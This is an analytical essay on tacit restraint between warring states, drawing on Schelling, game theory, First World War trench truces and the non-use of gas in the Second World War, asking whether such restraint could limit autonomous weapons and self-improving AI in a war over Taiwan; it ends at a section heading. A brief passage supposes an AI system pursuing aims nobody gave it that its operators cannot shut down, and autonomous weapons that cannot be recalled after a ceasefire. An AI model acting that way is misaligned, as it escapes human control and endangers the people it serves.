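# Tacit restraint between warring states and whether it could limit AI in wartime

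## What tacit restraint between enemies means

A state at war can use every weapon it has against every target it can reach, or it can hold back some weapons and spare some places. In *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished the Korean War of 1950–53 from unlimited wars because, although the density of fire matched the campaigns of both world wars, the United States used no nuclear weapons and bombed nothing in China, and its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces the passages.

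In a limited war, the sides leave some available weapons, targets or territory out of the fighting, and they may do so without discussing it. Tacit restraint means holding back from a usable means of war, without a wartime agreement, because one expects the enemy to hold back too. Each belligerent (a state fighting a war) watches what the other is not doing, and holds back from the same thing for as long as the other does.

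Schelling (2005) came close to this definition in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960. He proposed counting as arms control anything that Americans and Russians abstained from because they knew that "as long as each abstains the other probably will too". For example, neither side jammed the other's military communications or assassinated its leaders. Both had also stopped testing nuclear weapons for a time without signing anything, though each would probably have resumed if the other had. He put the limits that armies observe in a limited war in the same class. None of this required trust, and Schelling suspected that open distrust even helped, since two governments that pretend to trust each other may see less clearly where their interests overlap.

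### What it is easily confused with

A state's tacit restraint would weaken or end if its enemy stopped holding back, while other kinds of restraint might not. This difference offers a useful way to tell them apart.

A treaty can collapse in the same way as tacit restraint. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted written limits on missile defences, and each checked on the other by its own means. A treaty differs from tacit restraint in how the two sides learn where the limit is, because diplomats negotiate it and write it down, but the motive for keeping to it may be the same. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the security analysts Lamberth and Scharre conclude from past cases that legal status has little effect on whether states comply, and that fear of a response in kind has a large effect. Schelling likewise doubted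 that a written document would add much to the unspoken understanding against using nuclear weapons in a limited war.

Pure self-interest is harder to distinguish from tacit restraint, because tacit restraint is self-interested too. The difference is that tacit restraint depends on what the enemy does. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejected the idea of a system that would automatically launch a nuclear counter-strike if the country's leaders were dead. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount this in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They point out that a state that wants human control over its nuclear weapons for its own reasons may not need to verify what other states do. If the enemy automated its launch system, such a state would have no obvious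 reason to copy it.

Sometimes a state doesn't use a weapon because it doesn't have it. Horowitz and Scharre discuss a ban on uncrewed submarines, fighters and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, and add that to their knowledge no nuclear state deployed any. If two nuclear states had gone to war in 2021 without using one, that would not have been evidence of restraint.

Fear of a third party can also produce limits that look mutual from outside. According to Schelling, the United States in Korea was worried partly about the Soviet Union, which was not openly in the war but kept enormous forces in reserve and might have started another war in Europe. A government with that kind of worry might hold back even against an enemy that could not retaliate.

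Some real cases are hard to classify. Lamberth and Scharre list Germany's recall of its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War as an example of tacit understanding. In an earlier CNAS report, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), they wrote that Germany withdrew the bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German soldier they found carrying one. That account doesn't mention Britain or France giving up a weapon in return, so the recall looks more like one side yielding to a threat.

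Some evidence suggests that restraint is usually conditional. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Lamberth and Scharre report that he found a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "Unilateral restraint is rare." But Morrow studied written law, so his findings are better evidence of how states behave once a limit exists than of how enemies arrive at one without a text.

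### Unspoken limits that began in writing

Most standard examples of tacit restraint are partly explicit. Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining* and the next chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), called the agreement not to use poison gas in the Second World War "largely a tacit one", but acknowledged that it had antecedents. The main one was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war and which all the European participants had signed.

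In the passages on Isegoria, Schelling denies that the signatures explain why nobody used gas. The Protocol gave both sides a rule they could choose to keep, and each could enforce it only by threatening to use gas in return. Lamberth and Scharre note that before ratifying, Britain, France and the Soviet Union publicly declared that the agreement would stop binding them if another country broke it. Diplomats therefore set the rule in peacetime, and the warring states kept or broke it without negotiating.

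A public announcement can also propose a limit during a war. While American aircraft were attacking North Vietnam in 1964, after a clash in the Tonkin Gulf, President Lyndon Johnson went on television to call the response "limited and fitting". He added that the United States sought no wider war, and told his Secretary of State to make this clear to adversaries as well as friends. North Vietnam could know what limit Johnson was offering without answering him or accepting anything. Schelling argues more generally that one side can propose a rule on its own, and that an unwilling enemy cannot easily avoid hearing it.

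For this reason he treats tacit and explicit bargaining as the ends of a scale, with hints, leaks, partial messages and remarks to third parties in between. The definition of tacit restraint therefore excludes only agreements made during the war. Restraint can still be tacit when there is an old treaty or a one-sided warning, and these often supply the focal point. A focal point is an outcome that two people who cannot communicate both pick because each expects the other to find it obvious.

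### Autonomous weapons, self-improving AI and loss of control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Most military uses of it, such as software that predicts when a truck will need repair, have nothing to do with the kind of limit discussed here. Two narrower things matter more.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone qualifies if its crew sends it into an area to find and strike vehicles by itself, but not if a pilot steers it by radio, however advanced it is. Horowitz and Scharre explain that autonomy appeals to armed forces partly because it lets an uncrewed vehicle continue its mission without a reliable link to its controllers.

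Self-improving AI is AI that does much of the work of building more capable AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. This work happens in laboratories and data centres, far from any front. A warring state would value it mostly for what later generations could do, such as plan operations, break into networks or design weapons, and a government might well want those abilities badly during a war.

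Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Horowitz and Scharre describe a modest case in which political leaders agree to stop fighting, but hostilities continue because they have no communication link to some of their autonomous systems and cannot recall them. Similarly, armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after the signing of the treaty that ended the War of 1812, because the news travelled slowly. In the most extreme case, a highly capable system pursues aims nobody gave it and its operators cannot shut it down.

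A government that cannot stop a system cannot promise the enemy anything about what the system will do, so any ceasefire or limit becomes worth less to both sides. This follows directly from the case of the unreachable weapons. A further inference is that a self-improving system outside human control might do damage regardless of which state had built it, in which case the builder and its enemy would share the loss. Schelling made a similar argument in 1960, when he wrote that the superpowers had a common interest in avoiding false alarms, panic and "loss of control" that could lead to a war neither had planned. He was thinking of nuclear forces in a crisis, where each side believed that striking first was better than striking second.

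A shared danger does not by itself produce restraint. Horowitz and Scharre also describe pressure on armed forces to speed up operations and take people out of decisions, even though they would rather not, for fear that the enemy is doing the same.

### The question and its main case

The question is whether fear of losing control could limit some kinds of AI in wartime, as fear of retaliation is supposed to have limited the use of gas. The main case is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Suppose that Chinese forces blockade or invade it, American forces come to its defence, and both governments are using autonomous weapons in the fighting and developing advanced AI at home. Would either leave certain autonomous weapons unused, or hold back its work on self-improving AI, because it expected the other to do the same? Written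 rules from 1998 and 2014 already cover encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft, although Horowitz and Scharre observe that incidents continued despite them. Schelling used the strait between Taiwan and the mainland as an example of a stable unspoken boundary, because an attack across water makes it clear that the understanding is over. An invasion would cross that boundary on the first day, and the two sides would have to find other limits while fighting.

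Few writers have discussed tacit cooperation alongside AI, and those who have do so very briefly. Horowitz and Scharre mention "apparent tacit restraint" between the superpowers over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs (nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation), but only as Cold War history, and they place arms control for military AI outside the scope of their paper. A year later, Scharre and Lamberth wrote in a CNAS paper that arms control can succeed through tacit agreement, but that such cases are rare. They gave the same two weapons as examples and did not apply the idea to AI. In a 2023 article, Lamberth and Scharre mention "tacit cooperation without formal agreements" in passing and add the bayonet as an example.

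These examples are weak evidence about a war over Taiwan, because the superpowers were at peace with each other. The claim in the 2022 paper is also stronger than the one in the 2023 paper. The first is that the two states refrained from "pursuing" the weapons, and the second is only that they showed restraint in "deploying" them.

### Five conditions

Scharre and Lamberth, writing for CNAS, are more useful on why restraint lasts. They argue that success depends partly on how much states want a limit, which depends on the weapon's military value, its horribleness and the fear of reprisal. It also depends on whether the limit is workable. The line must be clear, states must be able to comply and to verify that others do, and the number of states that have to cooperate should be small. Adapted to a war between two main belligerents that have no agreement, their list gives five conditions to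 test on the historical cases and then on AI.

1. Both sides need a shared reason to hold back. Each must expect to be worse off if both use the weapon than if neither does. This can fail before a war even starts, because, as Schelling noticed, a state may prefer the prospect of an unlimited war if that prospect deters its enemy from starting one.

2. There must be a line that both sides recognise. Schelling thought it had to mark a difference in kind, since an enemy can only guess where to stop on a scale that runs from less to more.

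3. Each side needs a way to see a breach, which is an act that crosses the limit, whether or not a government ordered it. The detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment the other side learns of it, matters as well. Certainty may not be necessary. Schelling admitted that without inspections nobody could be sure the Russians were keeping to the pause in nuclear tests, and the pause held anyway for as long as he was describing it.

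4. Each side needs a way to answer a breach. A reprisal is a normally withheld act done in answer to a breach, to punish it and deter another. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling separates this from widening a war out of military need, as China did when it entered the Korean War to stop American forces from conquering the whole country. A belligerent that is already using everything it has cannot threaten a reprisal.

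5. Each government needs control over its own side. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint that both had shown over cities collapsed, as Lamberth and Scharre tell it. AI makes this condition awkward in a way that gas did not. The more a government doubts that it can control its own systems, the stronger its reason to hold them back, but the less its enemy can rely on those systems staying within any limit once they are in use.

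## How enemies settle on a limit without agreeing on one

Two governments that will not negotiate can share a limit only if they settle on the same one and each finds it worthwhile to stay within it. Schelling worked mainly on how enemies settle on the same limit, first in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957) and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which includes the article as a chapter. The theory of repeated games covers when staying within the limit is in each side's interest.

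### Guessing what the other side will guess

Suppose a man loses his wife in a department store and they haven't arranged where to meet. Asking where he would go in her place doesn't help him much, because her choice depends on where she thinks he will go. Schelling thought such couples often find each other anyway, because the same spot in the store strikes each of them as the one the other will think of.

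Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut. In one, they had to name heads or tails and would win only if they matched a partner they could not talk to. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails. In another, they had to meet someone in New York City without having arranged a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. When he asked for any positive number, two-fifths chose 1.

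An obvious answer worked better when it was the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads each picked a different one.

Enemies want different things, so Schelling changed the prizes. If both players said heads, A would get $3 and B would get $2. If both said tails, B would get $3 and A would get $2. If they differed, neither would get anything. Sixteen of the 22 A players said heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B players, even though heads gave them the smaller prize. If every player had chosen the side that offered them $3, nobody would have won anything.

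Schelling called this substantially better than chance, which overstates the result. If one pairs the answers at random, A and B match about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses and about 75 percent in the version where both wanted the same thing. In his sample, opposed interests removed most of the advantage over chance, but not all of it.

In the puzzle closest to a war, each player commanded troops on a map. Both commanders wanted land but not a fight, and they could avoid one only by sending their troops to the same line without talking. On one side 14 of 22 players chose the river, and a similar share did so on the other. The 15 players who chose something else drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them matched. The river was clearly the best choice, but both commanders had to pick it, so random pairings of all the answers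 avoid a battle only about four times in ten. The players were also all from one American city, had identical maps, and had no real troops at risk.

Two sides are more likely to settle on the same choice if one of them suggests it. In another puzzle, one player proposed the letter R, and a referee cut off communication before the other could reply. R was the proposer's best letter, but three of the four alternatives paid the other player more. Even so, 8 of the 9 people who had only heard the proposal chose R, as did 5 of the 8 who had made it. R was the only letter each player could expect the other to choose. This result is the experimental basis for Schelling's claim that a belligerent can propose a limit without getting an answer.

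### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Armies could have tried many partial rules for poison gas, such as using it only against soldiers, only in defence, only from shells and vehicles, or only after a warning. Schelling conceded that some such rule might have been more impartial than using no gas at all. But a government that proposed one by its conduct alone would have had to rely on the enemy to infer the rule from a handful of attacks, and he feared that one failed attempt might ruin the chance of any limit. Total abstention avoids this problem because the enemy has no partial rule to infer. This explains why total abstention was probably the limit the European powers would keep in 1939–45 if they kept any, though it doesn't by itself explain why they withheld gas.

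The drawback is that both sides have to accept the limits the situation offers, even when these favour one of them. A commander who wants a line five miles beyond the river can't get it, because nothing marks that line.

Rivers and borders also help an army to stop. If troops fall back to a river, both sides expect them to make a stand there, whereas troops who have retreated to an arbitrary point in a field may well retreat again. Schelling compared this to haggling over shares. Someone who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm at 50, but if he drops to 49 the other party will assume he is still giving ground. In Korea the sea surrounded most of the battlefield and a river marked most of the northern border. The 38th parallel was only a line on a map, but Schelling thought its earlier use as a boundary gave it much of the same power.

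Differences between types of weapon or types of help can also mark a limit. No size of atomic bomb is a natural maximum, so he expected a limit to hold only between atomic weapons and everything else. When the United States helped the French in Indochina, it sent equipment but no troops. It could have added aircraft and still shown where its involvement stopped. If it had sent a few infantry battalions, the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting the French, would have had no way to tell how many more were coming.

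A clear limit also makes the threat of reprisal more believable. If the limit is vague, both sides can pretend that no breach has occurred, and both would rather do that than fight. The enemy can foresee this and discount the threat.

Schelling gave different advice for acts that come in small steps, which qualifies his case for sharp lines. He thought that threatening to punish each step a little could be more credible than threatening one huge response at some critical point. A belligerent could in principle use such threats to hold an enemy to "not much more than now". It would need to detect each small step and have a small response ready, which is hard in the middle of a war.

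### When it pays to stay within the limit

Even when both sides recognise a line, each may still be tempted to cross it. The usual model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, on which the political scientist Robert Axelrod based *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In a war, each side chooses in each round whether to hold back a weapon or use it. The table shows one side's payoffs, using Axelrod's numbers, and the other side's payoffs mirror them.

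| | Enemy holds back | Enemy uses the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Use the weapon** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The order T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. Using the weapon gives 5 instead of 3 if the enemy holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't, so in a single round each side uses it. Both then get 1, although both could have had 3. (Axelrod also requires R to be larger than the average of T and S, so that the players can't do better by taking turns to exploit each other.)

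If the rounds repeat, each side might hold back until the other commits a breach, then use the weapon for the rest of the war. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger because it leaves no room for forgiveness, as Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. The weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. The round after that gets a weight of δ², and so on.

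A government that always holds back receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A government that commits a breach now receives T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Holding back is at least as good when R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the numbers in the table, this is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. At 0.5, restraint and a breach are both worth 6. At 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and a breach 9, while at 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7. A textbook chapter, *Supergames*, does the same calculation for two firms tempted to undercut each other, with payoffs of 25, 15 and 5, and also gets 0.5.

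Varying the numbers shows what puts a limit at risk. If the weapon is more decisive when only one side uses it, so that T is 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. If instead mutual use is less terrible than the governments had feared, so that P is 2, the threshold rises to about 0.67. S does not appear in the formula because each side assumes that the other is still holding back, but it matters a great deal to a government that suspects a secret breach.

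In a war, δ combines how much a government cares about the future with how likely another round is. Suppose a government cares about next month as much as this one, and the war has a 10 percent chance of ending each month. Then δ is 0.9, and the war will last ten months on average. With a δ of 0.5, it would last two rounds on average. A round is roughly the time it takes to notice a breach and answer it, so slow detection also lowers δ.

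Restraint is therefore most fragile when the war seems close to ending, whichever side is winning. A government that expects to fall within a month has little to fear from reprisals after that. The formula also assumes that a breach doesn't end the war. If a weapon could win the war before the enemy responded, its user would never face the long run of P that was supposed to deter its use.

Restraint is even harder to sustain when both sides know which round will be the last. In that round neither side has any future to protect, so both use the weapon. Both can foresee this in the round before, when holding back can no longer secure restraint in the last one, so they use it then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so restraint never starts. Axelrod, who takes the argument from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, replies that players rarely know which encounter will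 be their last, which is a fair reply for most wars. Governments may also care about what follows the war. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the chance of later ones, and enemies who expect to trade or negotiate again after an armistice still have future dealings to protect.

Even a high δ does not guarantee restraint. If each side expects the other to use the weapon in every round, neither gains by holding back, and a Northwestern University handout, *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that this too is an equilibrium. The formula shows when a limit can last once both sides expect it, but the theory still needs focal points to explain how they come to expect it and why they settle on one limit out of many.

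### Live and let live in the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War often kept such limits without orders, and usually against them. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, and Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, retells Ashworth's findings as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Large battles took up only about a tenth of soldiers' time in combat, according to Pan Macmillan's summary of Ashworth's book, *Trench Warfare 1914-18*. For the rest of that time, small units faced each other across 100 to 400 yards, often for long periods.

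Some of the earliest truces seem to have started at mealtimes. In November 1914 a British non-commissioned officer noticed that the front went quiet when the ration parties came up after dark, and he supposed that the Germans were fetching their food too. In the summer of 1915 a soldier remarked that it would be easy to shell the road that carried the enemy's rations, but that the enemy would then do the same. Neither side had to define a mealtime or a ration road for the other. Soldiers also arranged truces by shouting, until commanders court-martialled some of them and punished whole battalions. Wordless understandings lasted longer. Heavy rain stopped the fighting in some places, and the men sometimes didn't resume it when the weather improved.

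The men also made sure the enemy didn't mistake restraint for weakness. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. A British officer wrote that his men fired rifle grenades only when the Germans became noisy, because the Germans sent back three for every one. Axelrod suspects that such exchanges usually died down because many shots missed and the side that had started them chose not to go further. When a battalion left the line, about every eight days, its men told their replacements about the local understandings. Some artillery crews fired at the same target at the same minute every evening, which looked aggressive to headquarters but harmed nobody.

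Once, a salvo landed while British and Saxon soldiers stood in the open on their parapets. A German climbed back up, shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. His apology meant the British did not have to treat the salvo as a breach by the men opposite.

Headquarters on both sides wanted constant attacks but could not easily check who was shooting to kill, so the men could keep truces. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever its superiors asked for proof of a patrol. The truces ended when commanders began ordering raids, which sent parties of ten to two hundred men into the enemy's trenches. A raid produced either prisoners or casualties, which the men could not fake. The side that had been raided didn't know whether more raids would follow, and its headquarters could order one in return, so retaliation no longer died down. The British command had begun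 the raids largely to show the French that it was doing its part, and in Axelrod's account it did not quite realise that it was destroying the truces.

Scholars dispute whether the trenches were a prisoner's dilemma. On the political science site Good Authority, Andrew Gelman argues that Axelrod misapplied the game, and he credits Joanne Gowa with making the point in 1986. The dispute depends largely on whether T was larger than R. Axelrod assumes that a battalion gained by killing the men opposite, because it would then face fewer of them if a major battle came. But if firing mainly exposed a soldier to enemy fire, he had a good reason to hold back even without a threat of retaliation. The three-for-one grenades and the snipers' displays suggest that the men thought they needed a threat, but they don't show that the formula describes the men's choices.

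The truces are also an awkward precedent for restraint between states because battalions kept them, rather than governments or high commands. The Allied command believed that equal losses favoured the Allies, since Germany would run out of men first, so it saw the quiet that suited the battalions as a waste. The trenches are good evidence that enemies can establish a limit through habit and reprisal while they are at war, but a government that expects to win by attrition may not want one.

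### Objections to the theory

In *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, Kilgour and Zagare (2007) ask when a conflict between two rational states could stay limited. In their model, a Challenger decides whether to upset the status quo. If it does, the Defender can give in, respond at the same level or escalate, and each side can then answer an escalation by the other. Both prefer the status quo to a limited conflict, and a limited conflict to an all-out one.

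In Kilgour and Zagare's model, limited conflict never occurs when both sides know each other's preferences. A Challenger that foresees a limited conflict leaves the status quo alone, and one that foresees surrender acts and gets its way. Limited conflict is most likely when the Challenger expects the Defender to give in but meets resistance. The Challenger then infers that a Defender willing to fight at the lower level would probably escalate too, so it stops. Kilgour and Zagare see this pattern in the Fashoda crisis of 1898, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In all three, though, the Challenger backed down before a war began, so they are weak evidence about restraint between armies already fighting. Whenever the model has an equilibrium in which limited conflict is possible, it also has another that rules it out.

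Schelling has a good answer to most of these objections. The model stops after a few moves, so it leaves out the repeated reprisals that could hold a limit in place during a long war. Kilgour and Zagare acknowledge that it also leaves out states that would rather fight a limited war than accept the status quo. China might well be such a state if it invaded Taiwan fully expecting American resistance. Schelling also declined to estimate how often tacit bargaining succeeds. He thought the limits kept in Korea and the non-use of gas were better evidence that it could succeed than his own argument was, and he offered the theory as a guide to where limits are likely to fall.

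Kilgour and Zagare do follow Schelling in assuming that both sides recognise the line and know for certain whether anyone has crossed it, an assumption other critics question. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine objects that Schelling assumes belligerents are rational and know they are bargaining, and it questions whether bargaining exists at all if one side doesn't act as though it does. It notes that both sides in the Korean War treated the return of prisoners as non-negotiable while bargaining over other things. It also quotes Schelling's later complaint that the Viet Cong "weren't rational" because they would not give way to pain. But the Viet Cong may have valued victory more than he had supposed. In the repeated game, a mistake about the other side's payoffs is enough to make a limit fail.

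Anne-Marie Slaughter defends Schelling against the charge that he assumed perfect rationality. In her introduction to the 2020 edition of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), she quotes his warning that strategists must also deter the "nervous, hot-headed, frightened, desperate decision" that a false alarm might provoke. He clearly allowed for panic, but he was writing there about preventing an attack. A panicking government may still fail to notice a limit that its enemy is trying to keep.

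The political scientist Robert Jervis made such misreadings a central subject in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Kilgour and Zagare count him among the theorists who see escalation as a spiral largely outside human control, which would make restraint unlikely however sensible it was. A tacit limit could fail because one side holds back a weapon and the other concludes that it has none, or because a stray attack looks like the start of a new campaign. If retaliation is permanent, one such error ends the limit for good. With a 5 percent chance each month that one side mistook something innocent for a breach, the limit would last 20 months on average, even if both governments wanted to keep it forever.

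Schelling accepted that people read situations differently. He wrote that what stands out depends on "who the people are", and that only mathematicians would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular field. His best reply to the problem of misperception comes from another of his puzzles, in which two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without talking. Most of them divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. The extra information had made the subtler rule less obvious, so people used a cruder one. If war has the same effect, misperception is a reason to expect few and very simple limits, rather than none. It is also a strong reason to doubt any limit that only specialists could recognise.

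He also thought governments could improve their chances beforehand. They could decide who would send and receive messages, through which channels, and who would take over if those people were dead. They could also practice using mediators. He warned that in a nuclear war both sides were trying to restrain, twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact might reduce the chances of keeping it limited.

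## Why gas was not used in European combat in the Second World War

The European powers entered the war under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas but not its manufacture. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had reserved the right to reply in kind, so they could build up stocks without breaking any rule. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and the United States ratified it only in 1975, as Mattox notes in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*.

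An earlier written ban on gas had failed. At The Hague in 1899, most of the major powers renounced projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres and argued that this broke no rule because a canister was not a projectile. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the First World War, and Mattox puts the casualties at about 1.29 million. The 1925 Geneva Protocol closed the loophole by banning poison gas however it was delivered.

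In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany exchanged assurances that they would abide by the Protocol, according to the biologist Matthew Meselson (1969) in *Why Not Poison?*, a review of a book on chemical warfare by the American officer Frederic Brown. Preparations continued anyway, and in October the British War Cabinet stepped up production of phosgene, which attacks the lungs, and mustard gas, which blisters the skin and can contaminate ground for days, according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper. Estimates of wartime production vary, but they commonly put Germany's at about 70,000 tons and the United States' at well over 100,000. Britain held several tens of thousands of tons.

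About 12,000 tons of the German total was tabun, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes by stopping breathing. Meselson notes that only Germany knew of nerve gas, but German leaders apparently believed otherwise. In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a chemist at the firm IG Farben, what the enemy had. By his own later account, Ambros answered that other countries probably knew of tabun too, since chemists had published work on such compounds decades earlier. If he remembered correctly, this mistaken belief helped keep Germany from using its one clear advantage, although misperception usually threatens a tacit limit.

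### Public warnings in 1942 and 1943

By the spring of 1942 the Soviet government feared a German gas attack on the Eastern Front and had told Britain so. On 9 April Churchill telegraphed Stalin that he would warn Germany and Finland at the beginning of May. He also offered to supply mustard gas (Churchill Archives Centre catalogue, 1942). Phillips (2022), in *Eighty years ago the British risk compromising Ultra intelligence to ward off…*, attributes the public warning to an ambiguous German message that British codebreakers had deciphered. But unless the message arrived before 9 April, Churchill had already decided to issue the warning.

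In a radio broadcast on 10 May 1942, Churchill said that Britain would not use gas unless Germany used it first (*Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War*, 1942). Britain would treat an unprovoked gas attack on Russia "exactly as if it were used against ourselves", and would answer by spreading gas over military objectives across Germany. Churchill also told the British public to keep its precautions in order, which probably made the threat easier to believe.

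In a few sentences, Churchill had warned Hitler against using gas, extended the warning to cover an ally, and described the reprisal. He also left himself some discretion, since Britain would act only if it was satisfied that Hitler had used gas.

Britain renewed the warning in April 1943, after the Soviet embassy passed on information that gas supplies had reached German armies in Russia. The British statement, which a New Zealand newspaper printed (Papers Past, *Gas Warfare*), extended the threat to cover gas use by Germany's satellites. The State Department official Dunn (1943) noted in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* that President Franklin Roosevelt saw no useful purpose in adding anything at that point. Six weeks later Roosevelt changed his mind. A 10 June report in Papers Past's *Gas Warfare* quotes him promising "full and swift retaliation in kind" if any Axis power used gas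 against any of the Allies. He also pledged that the United States would never use it first.

The next day, Berlin radio denied any intention to use gas and accused the "Anglo-Saxons" of seeking an alibi for using weapons banned by international agreements, according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943). The reply was propaganda, but it shows that the warning had reached Germany and that German broadcasters referred to the same ban as the Allies.

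### When restraint nearly failed

By April 1940, British staff officers had begun to doubt the policy of using gas only in retaliation. A joint meeting of the General Staff and Air Staff that month warned that the policy might not survive once "the gloves are really off", The Herald reports. Britain was most likely to abandon it if German troops landed in England. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites some evidence that Britain would have used gas if the Germans had gained a foothold on the beaches. German planners expected Britain to do so. General Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote after the war that they had allowed for gas attacks on the approaching boats and for broad belts of mustard gas on shore.

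Churchill gave a different instruction on 28 September 1940, when he ordered a study of retaliation against German civilians. "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply," he wrote in a minute that appears in the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). Hitler had already postponed the invasion, so we don't know whether Churchill would have kept to this if German troops had landed.

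An accident at Bari, in southern Italy, put the limit on gas at risk, though neither side had chosen to use it. On 2 December 1943 German bombers attacked the harbour and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying about 2,000 mustard bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. Mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water, where sailors were swimming. Their doctors did not know what they had been exposed to, and many patients lay for hours in contaminated clothes. More than 600 servicemen and medical staff suffered mustard injuries and at least 83 died, but nobody made a reliable count of the civilian dead.

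The Allies worked hard to hide what had happened. The historian Richard Overy gives one reason for such secrecy in *Holding Their Breath*, his EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's 2023 history of Allied gas policy. If the enemy learned of gas stocks near the front, it might expect a gas attack and strike first. Preparing to retaliate can therefore endanger the restraint it is meant to protect, because the enemy cannot tell gas stored for reprisals from gas stored for a first attack.

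Germany had its best opportunity to use gas six months later, in Normandy. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces, wrote in his memoirs that his troops would have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach to even a light sprinkling of persistent gas. The head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service estimated in 1946 that heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. Both men had reasons to emphasize the danger, but their judgments make it hard to argue that gas had become useless. SIPRI mentions reports that Germany issued orders to use gas and then withdrew them.

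The next proposal to use gas came from London. German V-1 flying bombs had been hitting the city since June 1944. British officials had considered gassing the launch sites but dropped the idea, partly because the Allied air forces needed their aircraft for France. On 6 July Churchill told his military advisers that in a few weeks he might ask them to "drench Germany with poison gas". He expected worse attacks from the V-2 rocket. Jones and Lewis (1987) write in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* that intelligence estimates put the rocket's warhead at three to seven tons, though it actually weighed one ton, and that officials feared each rocket could cause up to 4,000 civilian casualties.

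When a limit on a weapon rests on fear of reprisal, the less frightened side may be tempted to break it. Churchill, for example, reasoned that the Germans had held back from gas only because they feared retaliation, and that Britain would benefit from anything that harmed them. He therefore took their restraint as evidence that Britain would win a gas war.

On 18 July Churchill suggested to a War Cabinet committee that Britain threaten to use gas if Germany launched its rockets. R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, was there and remembered that some people spoke firmly against the idea and nobody supported it. The Chiefs of Staff reported on 26 July that starting chemical warfare would be counter-productive. Churchill was unconvinced. He replied, "I cannot make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time," and asked them to raise the question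 again if things got worse. Lewis (2013) quotes the exchange in *Churchill and Gas*.

By the autumn some Nazi leaders wanted to use nerve gas whatever the consequences. At his trial in Nuremberg, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, named Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann among them. He also claimed that he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories and had told Hitler that starting a gas war was folly when the Allies controlled the air. Speer was on trial for his life, so his account of his own part deserves some suspicion. In his memoirs he described a conference at which Hitler suggested that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and that Britain and the United States would accept its use in the East because they also wanted the Soviets stopped. None of the generals agreed, and Hitler did not return to the subject. After Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in February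 1945, Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on Britain, but none took place.

By the logic of a repeated game, restraint should have collapsed this close to the regime's end. SIPRI finds that the more extreme party leaders were in fact becoming less afraid of retaliation. Their subordinates may have calculated differently, because a general or an industrial manager could expect to outlive the regime, and his home town was still within reach of Allied bombers. This is an inference, but it would explain why the limit held even after the leaders had lost interest in keeping it.

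### Victims who could not reply

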